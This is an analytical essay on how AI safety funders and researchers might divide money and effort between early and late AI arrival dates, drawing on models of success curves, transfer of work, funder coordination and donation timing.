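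A single percentage for each arrival date can describe two different situations. A planner may give late arrival a 50 per cent chance of success because events could go either way, or because the outcome is already nearly settled and the planner can't tell whether it will be success or failure. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a city council vote. A campaigner can do more if the members are undecided than if they will all follow a mayor who has already chosen a side, even if the campaigner would put the chance of winning at 50 per cent in both cases.

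Forethought's model assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log odds by a fixed amount α, whatever the true chance p. The planner doesn't know p and has only a distribution over it. The expected gain from the unit is then

α × (m(1 − m) − v),

where m is the mean of that distribution and v is its variance. More uncertainty about the true chance always lowers the expected gain. If the true chance is certainly 50 per cent, the bracket equals 0.25. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 99 per cent, the mean is still 50 per cent, but the bracket falls to 0.0099. Effort at that date then does no more good than at a date with a known 1 per cent chance of success.

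The correction can change which date looks better. Suppose early arrival has a well-understood 20 per cent chance of success, while late arrival is equally likely to have a 5 or a 95 per cent chance, depending on whether some future design proves easy to align. The chance for late arrival averages 50 per cent, but a unit of effort does 3.4 times as much good at the early date. Planners will probably be less sure about the later date, so the correction will often favour work on early arrival.

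Forethought uses the model to compare work on survival with work on flourishing, meaning a mostly great future for a humanity that has survived. Allowing for uncertainty about the true chance of success lowers the expected gain from work on flourishing by about 60 per cent. The expected gain from work on survival falls less, because people know more about survival, so that work looks about twice as promising relative to work on flourishing as it did before. These figures come from one researcher's rough distributions, and Forethought calls the overall update real but modest.

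Forethought acknowledges that the model fits some problems much better than others, since the effect of a unit of effort on the log odds can vary enormously even within one problem. The clearest exception is a problem that is solved once effort reaches a sharp threshold of unknown size. Any given amount of effort either reaches the threshold or doesn't, so the true chance of success is zero or 100 per cent, and the formula puts the expected gain from more effort at zero, even though the next unit may solve the problem. The correction therefore suits effort that nudges an uncertain political process, but it could badly undervalue research on a problem whose difficulty is fixed but unknown.

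## Concentrating over time and across many funders and researchers

With a budget of 100 units and a threshold of 80 for each date, a funder who decides once and alone can solve the problem for only one date. Real funders can also change their plans if AI hasn't arrived by the earlier date, reuse some of their early work, and combine their money with other people's. Any of these can make it possible to solve the problem for the other date too.

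### If the early date passes

Suppose the funder spends 80 units on early arrival, AI doesn't arrive, and a new budget of 80 comes in. The new budget meets the late threshold by itself, so the funder succeeds whichever date is right. An even split of the first budget would fail if AI arrived early, and would leave 130 units for the late date, 50 more than it needs. If the funder backs the early date first, a new budget of 60 would also be enough, since 20 units remain from the first.

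Later money has a similar effect when returns follow the S-curve x²/(x² + 2500). With even beliefs and a single budget of 100, the best plan was an even split. If another 80 will arrive after the early date has passed, the best plan is to spend 90 of the first 100 on early arrival and save 10. This gives a 76 per cent chance of success, compared with 69 per cent for splitting the first 100 evenly.

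Working time can't be saved, so the case for starting with the early date is stronger for researchers than for money. Imagine a field has 100 researchers and two equally likely dates to prepare for, five and ten years away. If everyone works on the early date first and then, if AI hasn't arrived, switches to the late one, each date gets 500 researcher-years. This equal split is the best one if returns are logarithmic. Dividing the researchers evenly today would give the late date three times as much work as the early one. If the field will be three times as large after the early date, everyone should start on early arrival as long as it has at least a 25 per cent chance. A field with diminishing returns may therefore do best to concentrate on one date at a time.

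Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists this flexibility as a reason to favour short timelines. People who prepared for an early arrival will have time to make new plans if new evidence about the pace of AI makes it look less likely, but people who prepared for a late arrival may have no time to switch.

The argument fails for work that needs years as well as money. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that setting a field's direction and helping it grow are worth most early, because later work builds on them. The same is true of work whose steps must be done in order. Detailed work on a particular danger is often worth more later, when people can see the danger clearly.

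Forethought's examples of slow work include outreach to school pupils, building an AI safety community in China, and supporting candidates for junior political office who may later reach more powerful positions. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate won't be ready by 2035 if diplomats start in 2030, however large their budget.

In the threshold example, the funder has 20 units to spare after meeting the early threshold. If preparing for late arrival requires no more than 20 units of slow work now, the funder can start that work immediately and leave the rest of the preparation for the new budget. If it requires 30, only 70 units remain for the early date, which is short of its threshold. The funder then has to choose between the dates again, however much money will come later.

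The new money may also not arrive. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, resources in 2035 would be two to six times those of 2027. But the field may lose credibility when a predicted early arrival date turns out to be wrong, as Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015, so the size of the later budget can depend on how people spent the earlier one and how they justified that spending.

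### Work that carries over

Suppose the budget is 100 units and each date has a threshold of 80. If three quarters of early work is still useful for late arrival, the 80 units spent on the early date count as 60 for the late one. The remaining 20 bring the late date up to 80, so the budget meets both thresholds. If only half carries over, the late date gets 60 units in total and falls short. In general, with a budget B and a threshold D for each date, meeting both thresholds requires that at least 2 − B/D of the early work carries over.

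Preparing for both dates takes less work if the work for each also helps with the other. If 60 per cent of the work for either date is useful for the other, 50 units on each gives both dates the equivalent of 80. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends this kind of investment, such as evaluation standards and monitoring infrastructure, which are valuable in many scenarios. It adds that many preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029.

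Transfer also changes where the next unit of effort should go. Let v(S) and v(L) be the value of a unit of early or late work on its own date, weighted by probability. If a share t of early work is useful later, and a share s of late work would be useful early, the next unit should go to early work when

v(S)/v(L) > (1 − t)/(1 − s).

If t is 75 per cent and s is 25 per cent, the right-hand side is one third, so early work is better even if late work is more than twice as valuable on its own date.

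The available estimates of transfer are guesses. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AI arrived in 2050. If that research lost its usefulness at a constant rate, 27 to 71 per cent would remain useful after eight years, the gap between arrival in 2027 and in 2035. They assumed that safety research in general decays more slowly, at 3 per cent a year, which leaves 79 per cent after eight years. Influence over AI developers decays much faster in their model, with a half-life of 2.8 years, so about 14 per cent would remain.

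Cook supplied these numbers and reported spending at least five minutes on each, but sometimes no more than that. Still, the contrast between research and influence is plausible. A method for finding deception in one model may work on its successors, but a good relationship with a company is worth little if a rival overtakes that company. Transfer could even be negative if AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify racing ahead.

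### Funders who act separately

If two funders have 50 units each and back different dates, they achieve nothing, because each date needs 80. Both may have reasoned correctly from their own beliefs. In the table, one funder gives early arrival a 60 per cent chance and the other gives late arrival a 60 per cent chance.

| Arrangement | Chance of success, in the view of the funder who expects early arrival | Chance of success, in the view of the funder who expects late arrival |
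|---|---|---|
| Each backs the date they expect | 0% | 0% |
| Both back early arrival | 60% | 40% |
| Both back late arrival | 40% | 60% |
| A coin toss chooses the date for both | 50% | 50% |

Each funder would do better to help with the other's preferred date than to act alone. Pooling the money makes success possible, but they still have to agree on a date. They can choose one by lottery, with each funder putting in 50 units and the winner deciding how to spend all 100. Even the loser sees a 40 per cent chance of success instead of none, provided that both keep to the result.

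Conditional pledges work best once funders agree on the date but each hopes that somebody else will pay. A funder promises money for a date only if the total reaches 80 units, and keeps the money if it doesn't. If each of the two funders promises 40 units if the other does the same, neither can give less without losing the project. This prevents a half-funded project, but if the two funders make pledges for different dates, neither pledge takes effect.

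Lotteries can also help a small donor when hardly anyone else is funding a date. On the S-curve, 10 units alone give a 3.8 per cent chance of success, while a one in five chance of controlling 50 units gives a 10 per cent chance overall. But if other people have already contributed 50 units, giving the 10 units directly would add 9 percentage points to the chance of success, and entering the lottery would add only 6.

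That total can matter more than the donor's own budget. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, jefftk (2025) imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others in 2025 and $10 million in 2026. A donor with $200,000 could give half in each year or everything in 2025. Giving the second $100,000 in 2025 would raise that year's funding by 9 per cent, while giving it in 2026 would raise funding for 2026 by only 1 per cent.

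On a logarithmic curve, this is a strong reason to give early and to the date with less money, but on a curve with a threshold, doing so could be a mistake. If the charity needs $5 million before it can do anything, the extra $100,000 is wasted in the first year but might complete a project in the second. A small donor therefore needs to know whether the community's funding has reached the point where returns diminish.

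### Individuals can specialise

One researcher in a field of thousands barely changes the marginal return on preparing for either arrival date. The researcher can therefore treat both returns as fixed and choose the date where their work would be more valuable, given their skills. If the field already has the right balance, preparing for either date is equally valuable at the margin, and the researcher can choose the one that better suits their skills.

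Suppose one person can do three units of early work a year or one of late work, and another has the opposite abilities. If both divide their time equally, they produce two units for each date. If both specialise, they produce three, so the community can spread its effort across both dates without any individual doing so.

Delaney applies this to careers, arguing that people who now work at leading AI companies or in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord likewise preferred specialisation within a shared portfolio. He thought it was fine to choose one time horizon, but a mistake to treat it as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

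Such uniform bets could easily happen if everyone reads the same advice. If the next researcher would do slightly more good on early work, and a thousand people each act on that fact, far too many may end up doing early work. A crude remedy is for each person to choose at random. If the field should split 60/40 in favour of early work, and each of 1,000 similar people picks it with a 60 per cent chance, about 600 will do so, give or take 15. This works when returns diminish. When work on a date achieves nothing until enough people join, someone needs to recruit them, because the first few will see no result from their own work.

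Reputation may also distort individual choices. Cotton-Barratt noted that people dislike looking wrong and it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem wasted afterwards. He thought this probably pushed people away from working on early arrival more than the appeal of concrete problems drew them towards it. He was writing when almost everyone expected AI to come late. By 2026, a person working on late arrival might face the greater risk of looking foolish.

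### What four analysts advised in 2026

Ord's case for more long-horizon work depends mainly on timing. In his March essay for Forethought, he suggests that the field may underrate projects that take five or more years, such as doctorates, new organisations and careers in government. On his forecast, a five-year project is still the best option if, ignoring the chance that it finishes too late, it is at least 1.25 times as good as the alternative. For someone who thinks AI has an even chance of arriving before the project finishes, it would have to be twice as good.

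Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be their best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He also assumes that returns diminish across the field. He thinks the field already hedges strongly against early arrival, so additional work aimed at later arrival may be worth more, though he admits the whole portfolio is hard to see. His median arrival date was still 2038 in July. The faster progress that Lifland's team reported in November weakens his argument about timing, but not his objection to everyone making the same bet.

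Greenblatt's advice that most people should focus on short timelines depends more on transfer. He expects work aimed at an early arrival to carry over fairly well to a late one and do little harm there. He thinks work aimed at a late arrival usually carries over less well, so t is greater than s. If transfer were equal in both directions, his argument would have to rely on probability and leverage, and he has reasons for both. He gave full automation of AI research a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five, and he thinks riskier worlds offer more leverage. He also finds it easier to plan for a world that resembles today's.

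Greenblatt's forecast of arrival differs from his view of when the important decisions will be made. According to an essay from Multiplier, he endorsed placing roughly 15 per cent of the importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent in 2033 to 2036, and 40 per cent later. The essay then adjusts for leverage by tripling the first period's weight and cutting the last period's to a third, which puts 44 per cent before 2029 and only 13 per cent after 2036. Its author took the multipliers from a 2024 survey about a slightly different question and warned that they might be totally wrong.

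The essay suggests that the field's existing allocation may already be close to these percentages. Dividing effort in these proportions makes sense only if returns diminish roughly logarithmically. If each period's leverage stayed the same no matter how much work it received, all effort should go to the period before 2029.

For work on preventing an AI takeover, Forethought's January research note recommends that experienced people who can start immediately work on short timelines, while funders aim closer to 2035. For improving the future after survival, it tentatively favours still later dates. Part of the reason for funders to aim closer to 2035 is that survival may be worth more if AI arrives then. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill each estimated the chance that humanity, having avoided a takeover, would also avoid four other failures.

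| Estimated chance | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and cooperate | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

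The two researchers' totals for 2027 differ fivefold, but both are higher for 2035, by 29 per cent for Taylor and 54 per cent for MacAskill. Forethought rounds these increases to 30 to 50 per cent. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

The figure is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 highest. The difference is also small compared with the tenfold gap in total effort that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues once expected between early and late arrival. Forethought's advice to funders depends more on the shape of the success curve. Forethought doubts that projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before 2027 ends, because they would have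 too little time to hire and train people. A skilled researcher doesn't face that limit, so the success curve for early arrival could be steep for additional experts even if it is nearly flat for additional billions of dollars.

Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines slightly stronger overall and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which a planner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will have arrived. On Ord's forecast, that is between 2029 and 2038. Work ready by then has a 70 per cent chance of being in time, but it helps with later arrivals only if it keeps its value. The advice therefore assumes that work for early dates transfers well to later ones and that people can change plans. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all dates. If each date has a sharp threshold and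 work transfers poorly between dates, a project designed for the 30th percentile might be useful only for a narrow range of arrival dates.

### Two older spending models

Two models calculate how quickly a funder should spend when the arrival date is unknown. The first, by Cook and Corlouer (October 2022), tracks a single funder's stocks of money, research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns interest. Doubling a year's spending produces only 23 per cent more progress on research and 15 per cent more on influence. Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, and the chance of success if AI arrives is a logistic function of that level. The model searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success across all arrival dates, with a small discount for other dangers. The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year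 until 2030.

| Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| 10% | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| 4% | About 35% | About 8% | About 5% |

Shorter timelines always raise the spending rate. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is likely to arrive soon, but more saving if it is likely to arrive late.

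Because the curve is S-shaped, a rich funder should spend quickly to reach the steep part, while a poor one should save until it can afford to. In a few cases the best plan is to save for late arrival even though AI will probably come early. In one of these, the initial chance of success is 0.1 per cent, research can largely replace influence, and the discount rate is low. Betting on early arrival instead makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence fades quickly or soon becomes expensive.

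Overall, though, a larger fortune has diminishing returns under their usual assumptions. Each extra $100 million of starting capital adds an average of 1.3 percentage points to the model's discounted chance of success between $40 million and $400 million, 0.5 points between $2 billion and $4 billion, and 0.1 points between $4 billion and $40 billion. Because each year's spending has steeply diminishing returns, the S-shape affects the timing of spending but doesn't make the total budget all-or-nothing.

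Their model also allows for a "fire alarm", a warning that AI is about to arrive. Being able to spend 10 per cent of the money in the last six months improved the result by 36 per cent. That figure deserves little weight because it depends on the unit of money. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so counting in millions of dollars instead of dollars changes the comparison.

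In Dickens's older model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, safety succeeds if total research reaches a threshold. Nobody knows the threshold, so Dickens represents it with a log-normal distribution. The funder decides once a decade how much to spend, and values any money left after AI arrives safely.

If the median arrival date is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5 per cent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent afterwards. If it is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 per cent a year. These schedules are gradual partly because the threshold is uncertain and partly because leftover money has value. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and under some conditions the best plan was to spend the whole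 budget at a single point in time.

Both models are now mainly of historical interest. Cook and Corlouer assumed a fund of at least $4 billion, based partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed a few weeks after they published. Their arrival dates are also late compared with the November 2026 forecasts. But those inputs don't affect the broad results that shorter timelines call for faster spending and that a poor funder facing an S-curve may need to save.

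A newer calculation, *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026), assumes that spreading is right and works out how to do it. It has no success curve, so it can't test concentration. Dickens wants to give equal amounts each year until AI arrives, and handles uncertainty by dividing the budget among possible dates. If arrival in five years and in ten are equally likely, half the money is given evenly over five years and half over ten. The donor therefore gives 15 per cent of the starting fund in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five. With a median arrival time of seven years, the first year's share is about 20 per cent.

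### Cheap research labour near arrival

AI that can do safety research could change the choice between dates, because a funder could save money and spend it on whichever date turns out to be right. Unspent money is still useful in 2035, unlike a programme designed for 2028.

Suppose each date needs 80 units of work. Half of that must be done in advance and is useful only for that date, while the funder can buy the other 40 units from AI researchers near arrival at a quarter of today's price. Advance work for both dates costs 80. The funder also needs a reserve of 10 to buy the later work, but only one, because AI arrives only once. The total is 90, so a budget of 100 covers both dates. At today's prices the reserve would have to be 40, and the total of 120 would exceed the budget.

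In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson consider the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. Investments might grow tenfold to a hundredfold by then, and AI workers would remove the hiring problems that make organisations slow to expand. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from one real project after another, which AI labour could not speed up.

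The size of the reserve is in dispute. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5 per cent of its current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N would give 30 to 50 per cent, and expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than the returns from investing in AI, because future donors already hold AI investments. If returns to spending are logarithmic, a donor's impact depends on its share of total funding. If its savings grow tenfold while everyone else's grow twentyfold, waiting halves its impact.

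A reserve is useful only if the funder recognises when to spend it, has time to spend it, and can trust the AI researchers. Forethought expects that if AI arrives later, the intelligence explosion will be slower, so people will have longer to hire controlled AI researchers of about human ability. If AI arrives in 2027, that period may be too short. Cheap AI labour therefore strengthens the case for having today's human researchers work on early arrival and keeping much of the money for later dates.

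Even within an intelligence explosion, it may be a mistake to save safety research for the end. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that goes from automated coding to surpassing top experts in 18 months and divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, so safety research that uses computing power taken from customers should be heaviest near the start. In the model, this schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. These figures depend on assumed levels of danger, and the case for concentrating research early may fail if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough during the 18 months.
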